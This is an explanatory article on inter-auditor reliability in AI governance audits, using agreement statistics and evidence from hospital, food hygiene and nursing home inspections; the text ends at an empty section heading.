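# Would Different Auditors Reach the Same Verdict on an AI System's Governance?

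## What a governance audit decides and how agreement is measured

A governance audit of an AI system checks an organisation's policies, processes and records for that system against stated criteria. The auditor asks who is responsible for the system's risks, where its data came from, whether staff can overrule it and what happens when it goes wrong. Testing the model is a different exercise, in which an engineer gives the system inputs and measures the outputs. *Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023) likewise distinguishes process-oriented audits, which look at a provider's governance structures and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which look at what the system can do.

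A third-party audit is an audit by a body independent of both the audited organisation and its customers. This is often a certification body, which audits organisations against a standard and issues certificates. An authority may accredit the certification body, which means formally recognising its competence and impartiality. Third-party audits are much older than AI. Mökander dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors, and traces safety auditing to the factories of the Industrial Revolution. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose similar audits for the developers of the most capable AI systems. They want auditors to examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole, because harm can arise from the interaction of software, hardware and governance even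 when a model never reaches the public.

Investors, regulators and customers rely on governance audits because they cannot inspect the organisation themselves. They normally see the work of only one auditor or team, so they cannot tell whether another competent auditor would have reached the same result.

### From criterion to verdict

A hypothetical logistics company uses software to score job applicants' CVs, and its recruiters read only those that score above a cut-off. The company wants an outside auditor to confirm that it controls the risk of unfair screening.

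The auditor needs criteria. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by staff of the auditing company BABL AI, contains 14 criteria for the bias audits that a New York City law requires of automated hiring tools. Three concern governance. The audited company must have a party accountable for risks of disparate impact (the software favouring applicants of one race or sex over another), define that party's duties, and show that the party has carried them out.

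Suppose the auditor is checking the requirement that the duties have been carried out. The logistics company has an AI risk committee, which under its charter must approve every change to the software before release. The company gives the auditor the charter, a year of minutes and a log of 24 changes. The auditor picks six changes, looks for the approval of each, and interviews the committee's chair and a developer to check that the records match what happened. Five approvals are in order, but the sixth is dated eleven days after the release.

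For each requirement, the auditor makes a finding, which is a judgement of whether the requirement is met. A finding that it is not met is called a nonconformity, and auditors usually grade it major or minor. The auditor then combines the findings into a verdict, which may be a pass or fail, a grade, or a decision to grant or refuse a certificate.

Many AI audits don't end in a verdict. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed 58 documents on audits that examine the wider system, not just the model. About a third of them (34.5%) provide for a pass/fail result or some other discrete outcome, and fewer than half use the word "auditor". The New York law does not require a hiring tool to pass its audit; the company must have the audit done and publish a summary. When there are no verdicts, anyone comparing two auditors has to compare their individual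 findings.

### Four points where two auditors can part

Auditors rarely look at everything, so they can differ in what they sample. Suppose that three of the company's 24 changes went out before the committee approved them. An auditor who draws six changes at random has a 40% chance of missing all three. If two auditors draw separately, there is a 48% chance that only one of them will find a late approval, even though neither has made a mistake. The sample also includes the people the auditor interviews and the systems the company lets the auditor examine. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this explicit. At the lower levels the auditor relies more on information from the company, and at the highest the auditor can rule out materially significant deception. The two highest levels are not yet feasible.

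Auditors given the same six records can still notice different things. The approval date is in the committee's minutes, and the release date is in the developers' log. One auditor compares the two dates, while another sees a signed approval and checks no further.

Auditors can also interpret the same criterion differently. If a committee reviewed every change but reviewed one of them late, auditors might disagree about whether it carried out its duty. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* calls for criteria that let an auditor form an unambiguous opinion, yet its own sub-criteria contain phrases such as "sufficiently rigorous", and it treats critical judgement as a fundamental feature of the method. In a small comparison reported in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 instances of AI security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the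 same score in 60% of instances. Their disagreements clustered where they had to decide whether to credit a practice that a document described but no separate record showed in operation. One example was a channel for reporting vulnerabilities that informal guidance implied but no formal policy set out.

Finally, the auditor decides where to set the pass line. Two auditors may both record the late approval as a nonconformity. One may call it minor and grant the certificate on condition that the company corrects it. The other may call it major and refuse the certificate, reasoning that a committee that approves changes after release controls nothing. Financial auditors have four types of opinion with settled definitions. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* finds no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

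Fixing one of these differences may not fix another. Clearer wording helps when auditors read a criterion differently, but not when one auditor happened to sample six good records.

### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is the degree to which different auditors give the same judgement of the same organisation, and validity is the degree to which their judgements are correct. If every auditor of the logistics company reads the charter and none opens the release log, they will all pass it and agree perfectly, whether or not the verdict is correct. NeoAcademic's *Computing Intraclass Correlations (ICC) as Estimates of Interrater Reliability in SPSS* (2011) explains that a reliability figure shows that raters are measuring something consistently, but not what they are measuring. Governance auditors who agree may be measuring the quality of the paperwork.

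Disagreement is more informative about error than agreement is. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony, a writer on strategy and decision-making, gives the example of two doctors with different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be wrong. Similarly, if two auditors issue opposite verdicts on 12 of 100 organisations, at least 12 of their 200 verdicts are wrong, so their average accuracy is at most 94%. It may be far lower, because they may also share errors on the other 88. The error that matters most for safety is the false pass, a favourable verdict on an organisation that does not meet the criteria, and it counts as agreement when both auditors make it.

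A correct verdict on the criteria also does not show that a system is safe. The New York law requires companies to disclose differences in selection rates between groups but not to reduce them, so an auditor could correctly certify that a tool complies with the law even if it continues to discriminate.

### Stringency, particular cases and the day of the week

Sibony wrote the book *Noise* with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgements that ought to be identical. They distinguish it from bias, which is the average error, whereas noise is the variability of the errors. If all auditors trust committee minutes too much, they share a bias that comparing them with each other will not reveal.

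Noise has three sources, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives examples of each from other professions. Level noise is a difference in average severity, as when some judges give longer sentences than others for bank robbery. Among auditors, this is a difference in stringency, or how strictly they judge across all cases. Pattern noise is a difference in how people react to particular cases, as when insurance underwriters price the same policy differently. An auditor who once worked in recruitment might be hard on hiring committees and easy on data records, while a former database engineer does the reverse, and the two could still fail the same number of companies. Occasion noise is variation within one person, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

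*Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the relation between them:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise here includes occasion noise. Because the terms are squared before they are added, removing one source lowers system noise by less than the size of that source. Suppose auditors score companies out of 100, with a level noise of 6 points and a pattern noise of 8. System noise is then 10 points. If training made every auditor equally strict on average, level noise would disappear, but system noise would only fall to 8 points.

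To measure noise, Kahneman and Sibony recommend a noise audit, in which many people judge the same case without consulting one another. One investment firm gave its analysts identical data on a company and found that any two analysts' valuations differed by 44% on average. The firm's leaders had not known the gap was so large. The judgments must be independent because, Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly, people drift towards a senior person's answer if that person speaks first. Unanimity within an audit team is therefore weak evidence that separate auditors would agree, since the team's members have talked all week and its leader signs the report.

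### Percentage agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two auditors give the same answer. It overstates how consistent their judgments are whenever one answer is much more common than the other. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, gives the example of an observer who answers "no" to every case. A colleague who considers each case and says "no" to 80 in 100 will agree with this observer 80% of the time. Similarly, an auditor who passed every company without reviewing any evidence would often agree with a careful auditor who passed most of them.

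The statistician Jacob Cohen devised kappa to deal with this. As McHugh explains in an article on agreement between raters, Cohen reasoned that people who are merely guessing will sometimes guess alike, and that a measure of reliability should allow for it. The formula is

κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share to expect by chance, given how often each auditor uses each answer. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance. It falls below 0 when the auditors agree less often than chance would have them do.

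Suppose two auditors each assess the same 100 firms and each pass 90.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| **A fails** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 firms, so p is 0.88. If their verdicts were independent, both would pass a firm with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so pₑ is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, which means the auditors achieved a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

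Each auditor fails ten firms, but only four firms fail with both. A firm that fails with one auditor therefore has a 60% chance of passing with the other. Researchers sometimes report agreement separately for each category, as *Factors contributing to visual intrapartum cardiotocograph interpretation variation among healthcare professionals* describes for readings of fetal heart traces. For these two auditors, agreement is 93% on passes and 40% on failures. A difference in strictness can't explain the disagreement, because both auditors pass exactly 90 firms and differ only on which firms should fail.

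A hundred firms is also a small sample for this purpose. Bland's formula gives a standard error of 0.18 here, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.69.

Kappa depends on how common each answer is. If the two auditors had each passed half the firms and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.76. In Bland's simple model of this effect, each observer is right with a fixed probability, whatever the true answer. Two auditors who are each right 95% of the time would have a kappa of 0.81 if half of all firms comply, 0.61 if 90% comply and 0.25 if 98% comply, although they agree on about 90% of firms in all three cases. Kappas from two industries with different failure rates are therefore hard to compare, and a low kappa does not prove that auditors are careless. It can still point to a real difficulty, because among 1,000 firms of which 980 comply,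 these auditors would each rightly fail 19 and wrongly fail 49.

### What the labels mean

Published studies often describe kappa values in words. In the most common scheme, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". On that scale, the two auditors show fair agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study, uses the scheme but acknowledges that its categories are arbitrary. Bland holds that what counts as good agreement depends on how people use the assessment.

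The labels also depend on how kappa is weighted. On a scale with several grades, analysts can weight kappa so that small disagreements count less than large ones. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, the two assessors were within one grade of each other in 96.7% of the 30 instances. Their kappa was 0.58 ("moderate") with linear weights and 0.73 ("substantial") with quadratic weights.

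These words are conventions for describing results. None of the boundaries reflects the consequences of a false pass, so none can serve as a safety threshold.

### More than two auditors, and scores instead of verdicts

Cohen's kappa compares two assessors. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it works with any number of assessors, with ordered scales and with missing data, so it can handle a pool of auditors of whom only some visited each site. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two auditors and their 100 firms, alpha is 0.34, almost the same as kappa. The analyst must also decide how much worse a two-grade gap is than a one-grade gap. In the paper's example, with four observers, 12 items and some missing values, alpha is 0.74 if every mismatch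 counts equally and 0.82 if the values are treated as ranks.

For numerical scores, researchers tend to use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between cases and not from the assessors. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) illustrates this with invented measurements of spinal movement. The true values have a variance of 9.6 and the errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability is 9.6 / (9.6 + 12.8), or 0.43. As with kappa, a low figure may mean only that the cases were much alike.

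Koo and Li list ten forms of the ICC, and for audits the choice between "consistency" and "absolute agreement" matters. Suppose one auditor gives three firms 60, 70 and 80 points and another gives them 50, 60 and 70. They rank the firms identically, and the ICC for consistency is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.67 because the second auditor scores every firm ten points lower. With a pass mark of 65, the middle firm passes with the first auditor and fails with the second. A study that reports only consistency would not show this difference in strictness.

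### Why long lists of criteria matter

All these measures can describe agreement on single findings or on whole verdicts, and the two results can differ widely. Audits against about 40 requirements are not unusual. The 14 criteria for New York's hiring tools, for example, break down into 38 sub-criteria. Suppose two auditors agree on each of 40 requirements 98% of the time, and that agreement on one requirement is independent of agreement on the others. The chance that their complete lists of findings match is 0.98^40, or about 45%. For the lists to match 95% of the time, agreement on each requirement would have to reach 99.87%.

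Real findings are not independent, because an auditor who is lenient on one requirement tends to be lenient on others. Disagreements therefore cluster in some audits, and full matches are more common than the 45% expected if findings were independent. But 98% agreement may be less impressive than it sounds when nonconformities are rare. Artstein describes a text-labelling task in which only about 200 of 19,000 words belonged to the category of interest. Two labellers who picked completely different sets of 200 words would still agree on 98% of the text. Similarly, two auditors who each record one nonconformity per hundred requirements, but never the same one, agree on 98% of their findings.

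How much auditors' disagreements affect the verdict depends on the rule for passing. If a single nonconformity is enough to refuse a certificate, one disputed requirement out of 40 can reverse the result. If the rule tolerates several minor nonconformities, most such disagreements won't change the result, and two auditors may issue the same certificate but list different faults. The logistics company would then get its certificate either way, but only one of the two auditors might tell it that its committee was approving changes late.

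## Food and healthcare inspectors assessing the same case

Few people have compared two auditors of the same AI company, but researchers and regulators have compared inspectors of hospitals, nursing homes and kitchens since at least the early 1990s. An inspector's job is close to a governance auditor's, since both involve reading records and deciding on a grade.

The cheapest way to compare inspectors is to send the same written case, called a vignette, to many of them. They all have the same evidence, so any differences in their answers come from how they judge it. But vignettes don't test how inspectors search for evidence, so they can't detect an auditor who would never have opened the logistics company's release log.

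### Ten descriptions of hospital care

The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, sends teams of its own staff, clinicians, managers and patient advocates to inspect hospitals. They rate services as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate in each of five domains: safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership. The CQC piloted this system in 2013 and 2014. *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?* (Boyd, Addicott and colleagues, 2016) tested how consistently inspectors used it.

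Researchers took ten short extracts from earlier Care Quality Commission (CQC) reports and sent them to people who had just taken part in inspections of 19 hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals. Of the people they approached, 286 (65%) assigned a domain and a rating to all ten. Alliance Manchester Business School's *Can you rely on hospital ratings?*, a summary by two of the researchers, gives examples of the extracts. In one, managers are still developing a plan to deal with bullying. In another, 40% of staff are behind with their mandatory training.

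Individual inspectors agreed fairly well on ratings (Krippendorff's alpha 0.79). However, the researchers had picked vignettes from different rating levels, which makes a high alpha easier to reach, and on an ordered scale alpha treats a one-grade difference as small. For each vignette, nearly all the answers fell into one grade or two neighbouring grades. In one case, 93% of inspectors chose "good". In another, 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good", which for a hospital is the difference between an unfavourable verdict and a favourable one.

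Inspectors agreed much less about which domain a description belonged to. Alpha was 0.34 overall, and ranged from 0.94 on one vignette to 0.07, barely better than chance, on another. The domains overlap, and one inspector observed that a lack of translation services makes care less safe, but that providing them is also a matter of responsiveness and effectiveness. On one vignette, CQC staff tended to choose responsiveness and doctors tended to choose safety. Inspectors had the most trouble with leadership. Some found it hard to separate from the other domains, and some did not know which level of the organisation they were supposed to assess.

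Each domain gets its own rating, so where inspectors place a finding affects the result. A CQC team leader told the researchers that ratings had changed "quite dramatically" when the team wrote its report and debated where each point belonged. AI governance criteria also overlap. The logistics company's late approval could count against accountability, change control or human oversight. If the rules allowed one minor nonconformity in each area, the auditor's choice of area could decide the verdict.

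Simplifying the categories might help. When Boyd and colleagues merged effectiveness, caring and responsiveness in their analysis, alpha for groups of five inspectors rose from 0.55 to 0.72. But they used only ten vignettes, so an increase of that size could be due to chance.

### What a team adds

The researchers simulated those groups of five because CQC inspectors work in teams. They combined individual answers into groups and took each group's majority answer, breaking ties at random. For domains, alpha rose from 0.34 for individuals to 0.46 for groups of three, 0.51 for groups of four and 0.55 for groups of five. For ratings, it rose from 0.79 for individuals to 0.85 for groups of five, with a wide confidence interval of 0.57 to 0.95. Mixing professions within a group or giving extra weight to its CQC leader made almost no difference.

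Members of a simulated team don't confer, so the whole gain in agreement comes from voting. Voting reduces the effect of stray opinions, but it can't settle a question on which inspectors as a whole are divided. On the vignette that 93% of inspectors rated "good", two inspectors picked at random would agree about 87% of the time, and two groups of five would agree about 99% of the time. On the vignette that split 51 to 48, two inspectors would agree about half the time, and so would two groups of five.

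The researchers watched nine real inspections and carried out more than 60 interviews with inspectors and hospital staff. Teams met twice a day to compare their assessments. Members usually felt that they had reached a consensus, and one team leader recalled a dispute over only one of 40 ratings. But the researchers also saw meetings that were too short, in which views became more polarised, or in which some members took little part. The discussions concentrated on ratings. Inspectors mostly chose the domains alone or in pairs, although they disagreed more about domains than about ratings. Nobody sent a second team to the same hospital, so the study can't show whether another team would have reached the same consensus.

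Inspectors' profession, seniority and experience explained only a small part of their disagreements, and sometimes the more experienced inspectors disagreed more. The most frequent predictor of how an inspector rated a vignette was how that inspector had rated the others. This suggests that some inspectors are stricter than others, which researchers can measure better in large sets of inspection records.

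Some disagreements were about principle. One team argued over a department with three "never events" in six months. These are serious incidents that a hospital should always be able to prevent. One member asked how anyone could call such a department good. Another replied that its new precautions were the best he had ever seen. CQC policy was to rate current quality, not recent effort, but some inspectors thought this counterproductive and gave credit for effort anyway. Auditors could easily disagree in the same way about an AI developer that responded well to a serious incident.

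A typical hospital inspection produces 40 ratings, which the CQC combines into higher-level ratings. Boyd and colleagues want a rule for combining them under which one or two questionable ratings can't change the result, and they doubt that the CQC had one.

### Seeing a fault and leaving it out

An inspector who has found a fault still has to decide whether to write it down. In *Factors That Influence Whether Health Inspectors Write Down Violations on Inspection Reports* (2014), Johnson, Almanza and Nelson described four faults to 116 food inspectors in Indiana and asked how likely they were to record each one, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The two critical faults were chicken held for serving at 130°F (54°C), which is too cool, and insecticide stored next to food. The other two were a food handler without a proper hair restraint and missing coving, the strip that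 seals the foot of a wall.

Three-quarters of the inspectors answered 7 for the insecticide and 64% did so for the chicken, although 7% chose the unlikely side of the scale for the chicken. Answers about the coving varied much more, with 23% of inspectors choosing 7 and another 23% choosing 1, 2 or 3. The inspectors did not have to find these faults themselves, so two of them could see the same wall in the same kitchen and still file different reports.

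Inspectors said they would be more likely to record all four faults if the manager argued and was hostile, and less likely to record the two minor ones if the manager corrected them on the spot. They also leaned towards leaving faults out if they had inspected the place for years or knew the manager through a community organisation. They said being short of time made no significant difference. Most believed that a fault they left out was less likely to be corrected.

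An AI company's compliance manager might likewise produce a missing approval form during the interview. One auditor may record the nonconformity as corrected, while another may not record it. Someone comparing the two reports would probably conclude that the auditors found different things.

The inspectors described their own behaviour, and people tend to report what they think they ought to do, so omissions may be more common than the inspectors reported. All the respondents worked in one state. Johnson and colleagues calculated averages and distributions but no measure of agreement, so their results can't be compared with the CQC figures.

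### One fictional business, hundreds of councils

The UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA) runs paper exercises on a larger scale. Local councils inspect food businesses and rate their hygiene from 0 to 5. For a consistency exercise, the FSA asks all the councils to rate the same fictional business. It has since offered the 2015 to 2017 exercises, which feature a restaurant, a guesthouse and a mobile pizza seller, as practice for new officers.

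For one exercise, the FSA designed a business that should earn a 5, although some of its procedures needed tightening. The Grocer reported that nearly one in ten of the 350 councils gave it a 3 or lower. Sixteen gave it a 1, and one gave it a 0.

Because the FSA had settled the right answer beforehand, the exercise measured accuracy as well as agreement. But the business deserved the top rating, so councils could err only by rating it too low, and false passes were impossible. In the seventh exercise, about a company that made frozen ready meals, the expected rating was 3, so councils could err either way. According to the British Frozen Food Federation's *FSA PUBLISH INITIAL FINDINGS OF FHRS CONSISTENCY EXERCISE*, 319 of 343 councils took part and most of them gave a 3. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and it doesn't show how many of the others were too lenient.

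The Food Standards Agency (FSA) defended the councils by pointing out that officers working on paper must take everything at face value. Under the instructions for the restaurant exercise, in the agency's *The assessment*, officers must consider only the information provided and not speculate. In a real kitchen, an officer who doubts the temperature log can open the fridge and question the chef. This could make officers' verdicts more alike, because they can clear up doubts, or less alike, if they open different fridges.

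### Two kitchens that stayed the same

To find out, the FSA commissioned an experiment with real rooms. Nieboer, Reader and Leardini (2015), in *Consistency and cognitive influences on the expert judgement of Environmental Health Officers*, set up two kitchens at the London School of Economics, each with a chef, an assistant, food, equipment and partly completed paperwork. One was preparing to sell pies and the other was making sandwiches. Thirty-five council officers inspected both kitchens, one officer at a time, for 30 minutes each. These were the ratings from officers who gave a clear figure between 1 and 5:

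| Rating | Pie kitchen | Sandwich kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 |
| **Officers** | 34 | 32 |

Two officers picked at random from the table would have given the same rating 34% of the time for the pie kitchen and 28% of the time for the sandwich kitchen. The scheme describes a rating of 3 as "generally satisfactory". Sixteen officers rated the sandwich kitchen 3 or higher and 16 rated it lower. If 3 were the pass mark, two officers picked at random would have reached opposite verdicts on the sandwich kitchen 52% of the time.

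An officer bases the rating on three scores, for hygiene, the structure of the premises and confidence in management. Lower scores are better. Confidence in management covers matters such as food safety procedures, records, and staff knowledge and training. It is the part most like a governance audit, and the officers' scores varied most on it. For the sandwich kitchen, 17 officers scored management at 10, 17 at 20 and one at 30. The scheme has no management score between 10 and 20, and a 20 limits the overall rating to 1 however clean the kitchen is. Choosing 20 instead of 10 could therefore move the kitchen from a middling rating to a very poor one.

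Officers knew they were likely to disagree about management, which they mentioned most often when Nieboer and colleagues asked why a colleague might have rated a kitchen differently. Some officers treated the half-completed safety paperwork as a serious failing, while others gave more weight to the actual risk on the day. Some were lenient because the business was new and a bad rating could ruin it, but others thought a new business was easier to run and had less excuse. The two assessors who scored AI security controls had a similar disagreement about how much credit to give when documents and evidence of practice don't match.

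Officers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues would agree with them. For the sandwich kitchen, about three-quarters expected at least 60% of other officers to choose the same rating, but no more than 38% chose any one rating. An auditor's feeling that a case is clear is poor evidence that another auditor would agree.

The researchers also tested two possible causes of inconsistency. They told half the officers that the pie kitchen had previously earned a 2 and the other half that it had earned a 5. In the sandwich kitchen, they varied whether the first sign officers saw gave a good or bad impression. Neither change had a significant effect on the ratings, but with about 17 officers in each group, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

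The experiment let officers choose where to look and what to ask, as they would on a real visit, while keeping the kitchen the same for each officer, a combination that is hard to achieve. Real restaurants can be used for smaller comparisons, as when King County in Washington State sent out food inspectors in pairs for a trial of peer review. The experiment was still artificial in some ways. The officers were volunteers and mostly very experienced. They had only half an hour, could not speak to the chef's manager and did not have the scheme's guidance documents with them. With more time and the guidance, they might have agreed more.

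Two Food Standards Agency (FSA) pilots with large companies had better results. In WiredGov's *Regulating Our Future audit data research published*, the FSA reports that Bristol City Council officers and the external auditors of the pub company Mitchells & Butlers assessed and scored compliance in a similar way during shadow inspections. For the other pilot, the FSA gave volunteer officers audit data from six Tesco stores and asked them to estimate each store's rating. Their estimates matched the official ratings to "a good degree". Six stores is a small sample, and chains with central procedures may present fewer borderline cases than a sandwich maker in its first weeks. Agreement would also have been easy if nearly all the stores deserved a 5.

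### Inspecting the same nursing home twice

The largest set of repeat inspections comes from American nursing homes. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, pays the states to inspect each home about once a year against some 200 federal standards. Federal law requires CMS to check at least 5% of the homes each state inspects. Sometimes CMS inspectors observe the state team during its inspection. In a comparative survey, they inspect the home again on their own and only afterwards compare their list of deficiencies with the state's.

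A nursing home can change between the two visits. For example, a resident with a pressure sore may have moved in after the state team left. To limit this, CMS has called for the second visit 10 to 30 working days after the first. It also requires the federal team's sample to include at least half of the residents the state team sampled, and expects the two teams to be about the same size. When federal inspectors find an additional deficiency, they must decide whether the state team should have cited it on the evidence available at the time.

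GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers 1,139 comparative surveys from the fiscal years 2002 to 2008. In 161 of them (14%), the state team missed at least one serious deficiency, meaning one that harmed residents or put them at risk of death or serious injury. The yearly figure ranged from 11.1% to 17.5% and was 12.3% in 2008. State teams also noticed some serious problems but graded them too low, and including these raises the overall figure to 15.5%. In about 70% of the surveys, the state team missed at least one less serious deficiency, meaning one with the potential for more than minimal harm.

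The 70% may be less bad than it sounds, because the list of standards is so long. If a team wrongly passed a home on only 0.6% of the standards, and its errors were independent, it would still miss at least one problem in 70% of its inspections.

The 14%, however, makes state inspections look more reliable than they were, because most homes had no serious deficiency to miss. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) reports that states cited serious deficiencies in about one home in five in 2007. The share of re-inspected homes where the state missed a serious deficiency was therefore not far below the share of all homes where states found one. This comparison is rough, since CMS does not choose homes for re-inspection at random and GAO warns against applying its figures to all state inspections.

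These figures also include only problems that the state team missed and the federal team found, not those the federal team missed. After comparing the two sets of results, federal inspectors themselves decide whether the state team should have seen a problem. They can be wrong too, and guidance from CMS (2026) explains how a state can ask for a federal finding to be reconsidered. A comparative survey is better evidence that one team missed something than of how often two equally good teams would agree.

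The results differed greatly between states. Between 2002 and 2007, nine states missed serious deficiencies in at least a quarter of their comparative surveys, and seven missed none. Some of these rates are based on very few surveys. South Dakota had the highest rate for the whole period to 2008, at 36%, but that was five surveys out of 14.

Repeat visits include the search for evidence, so they can expose faults that a vignette would not reveal. Federal inspectors also observed 4,023 state inspections between 2002 and 2007, and GAO found two weaknesses in their reports that could explain the missed deficiencies. Some state inspectors investigated poorly, and some collected the right information but did not put it together well enough to decide whether there was a deficiency. Six of the nine states with the highest rates of missed serious deficiencies scored worse than the national average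 on both skills. Clearer criteria might help inspectors make that decision, but they would do little to help an inspector who never checked whether residents were losing weight.

GAO's figures stop at 2008, and the more recent ones measure something different. CMS has set a pass mark for states of 90%, based on a composite score from its comparative surveys. It did not score states on this measure for fiscal year 2023, telling them that changes to the measure and its calculation had caused problems. Looking at CMS's wider set of measures, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS Should Take Further Action To Address States With Poor Performance* (2022) found that 28 of 52 state agencies had failed the same measure or measures in at least three of the four years from 2015 to 2018. CMS also planned fewer federal checks in fiscal year 2026 because of the 2025 government shutdown, according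 to KFF's *A Closer Look at Deficiencies in Nursing Homes*.

### When the second team has a different brief

American hospitals can qualify for payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, by passing an inspection by a private accreditor, most often the Joint Commission. CMS has state inspectors re-inspect a sample of these hospitals. A 2004 GAO report examined 500 of these re-inspections from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. State inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had not identified them in 123 of those.

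That is 25% of all the hospitals in the sample but 78% of those with serious deficiencies. The second figure is more useful for safety because it shows how often the accreditor missed a problem that existed. It may partly reflect a difference in standards, though, since the Joint Commission inspected against its own and the state teams against Medicare's, and a hospital could meet one set and fail the other. The Joint Commission also changed its inspection process in 2004, so the figures describe a process it no longer uses.

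Differences in criteria and timing also complicate one of the best-known cases of opposite verdicts. In 2008 and 2009, products from the Peanut Corporation of America caused a salmonella outbreak that made more than 700 people ill and was linked to nine deaths. The auditing firm AIB International had rated the company's plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior" in March 2008. Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the Blakely plant in 2002 and to another Peanut Corporation plant, in Plainview, Texas, in 2006, and both times decided not to buy from the company, according to documents a US House subcommittee released in 2009.

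The two groups of auditors had only the Blakely plant in common and visited it six years apart, so this isn't a case of two auditors seeing the same factory and disagreeing, as people often describe it. They also used different criteria: Nestlé's auditors applied its requirements for its own suppliers, while AIB used its own standards. Although the case can't show how often competent auditors disagree, it shows that a company can hold an excellent audit result for a plant that another auditor had once rejected, and that a customer who sees only the favourable result has no way of knowing about the rejection.

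Researchers can avoid these problems by sending two teams to the same place at the same time with the same standards. Greenfield and colleagues did this with two accreditation teams at a large Australian teaching hospital. According to Boyd and colleagues' summary of the study, agreement between the teams was high because they had applied the standards consistently. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one hospital. The study's subtitle, *lessons learnt when things went awry*, also suggests that such comparisons are difficult to run.

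Inspectors of Australian nursing homes have also agreed well with each other, while researchers in the United States have found low agreement. Boyd and colleagues think the standards may be part of the reason, since a few broad standards may be more reliable than many detailed ones. Inspectors can keep a few standards in mind throughout a visit, and a team has time to discuss whether it has enough evidence on each. If this is right, a longer checklist could make AI governance audits less consistent.

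Dutch evidence complicates that explanation. Nursing home inspectors in the Netherlands differed significantly from one another on 14 of 25 criteria. In another Dutch study, inspectors differed in how they interpreted the criteria on both a loosely structured form for hospitals and a highly structured one for nursing homes. The CQC had only five broad domains, and its inspectors still often disagreed about which one a problem belonged to.

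## What large sets of inspection records show

Sending a second team to every site is expensive, and few agencies do it. But agencies keep records of ordinary inspections that list the inspector, the site, the date and each violation. Two inspectors rarely see the same kitchen on the same day, but if they take turns at the same kitchens over several years, researchers can estimate how strict each of them is and what makes the same person stricter on one visit than on another.

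### Separating the inspector from the site

Suppose inspector A works mostly in an old town centre and records about ten violations per visit, while inspector B works mostly in a new shopping centre and records about six. Then they swap districts for a few months. B now records nine per visit in the old town, and A records seven in the shopping centre. At the same restaurants, A finds one more violation per visit than B, so the other three in the original gap of four came from differences between the restaurants.

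Researchers make this comparison for all inspectors at once by fitting an equation to the records:

violations = site effect + inspector effect + month effect + remainder

The site effect is a number for each restaurant that captures whatever stays the same about it, such as its building. The month effect captures the season and any change in the rules. Researchers usually add terms for the site's inspection history, such as the time since the last visit. They can compare two inspectors who share no restaurants, provided each shares some with a third. But if nobody else ever works in an inspector's district, researchers can't tell whether the inspector is strict or the district is dirty. A certification body that kept one auditor on each AI client could not run this analysis on its own records.

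The method assumes that, with these things held constant, the choice of inspector is unrelated to changes in the site's condition. If an agency sent its toughest inspectors to restaurants in decline, those inspectors would look stricter than they are, because the site effect captures only a restaurant's usual condition.

Jin and Lee (2014) point out in *A Tale of Repetition* that sites may also adapt to their inspectors. A restaurant that expects a strict inspector cleans up, and the inspector then finds less. The inspector effect therefore reflects both how hard the inspector looks and how well the restaurant has prepared, so real differences in strictness may be larger than they appear.

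Finally, the records show which inspectors report more violations, but not which inspectors are right. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017), like other research on inspection bias, assumes that inspectors miss violations but don't invent them, because they need evidence for each citation. If so, the higher count is more accurate. The assumption is less safe for governance audits, where an auditor can read a phrase like "sufficiently rigorous" too strictly and record a nonconformity that isn't there.

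### Strict and lenient inspectors

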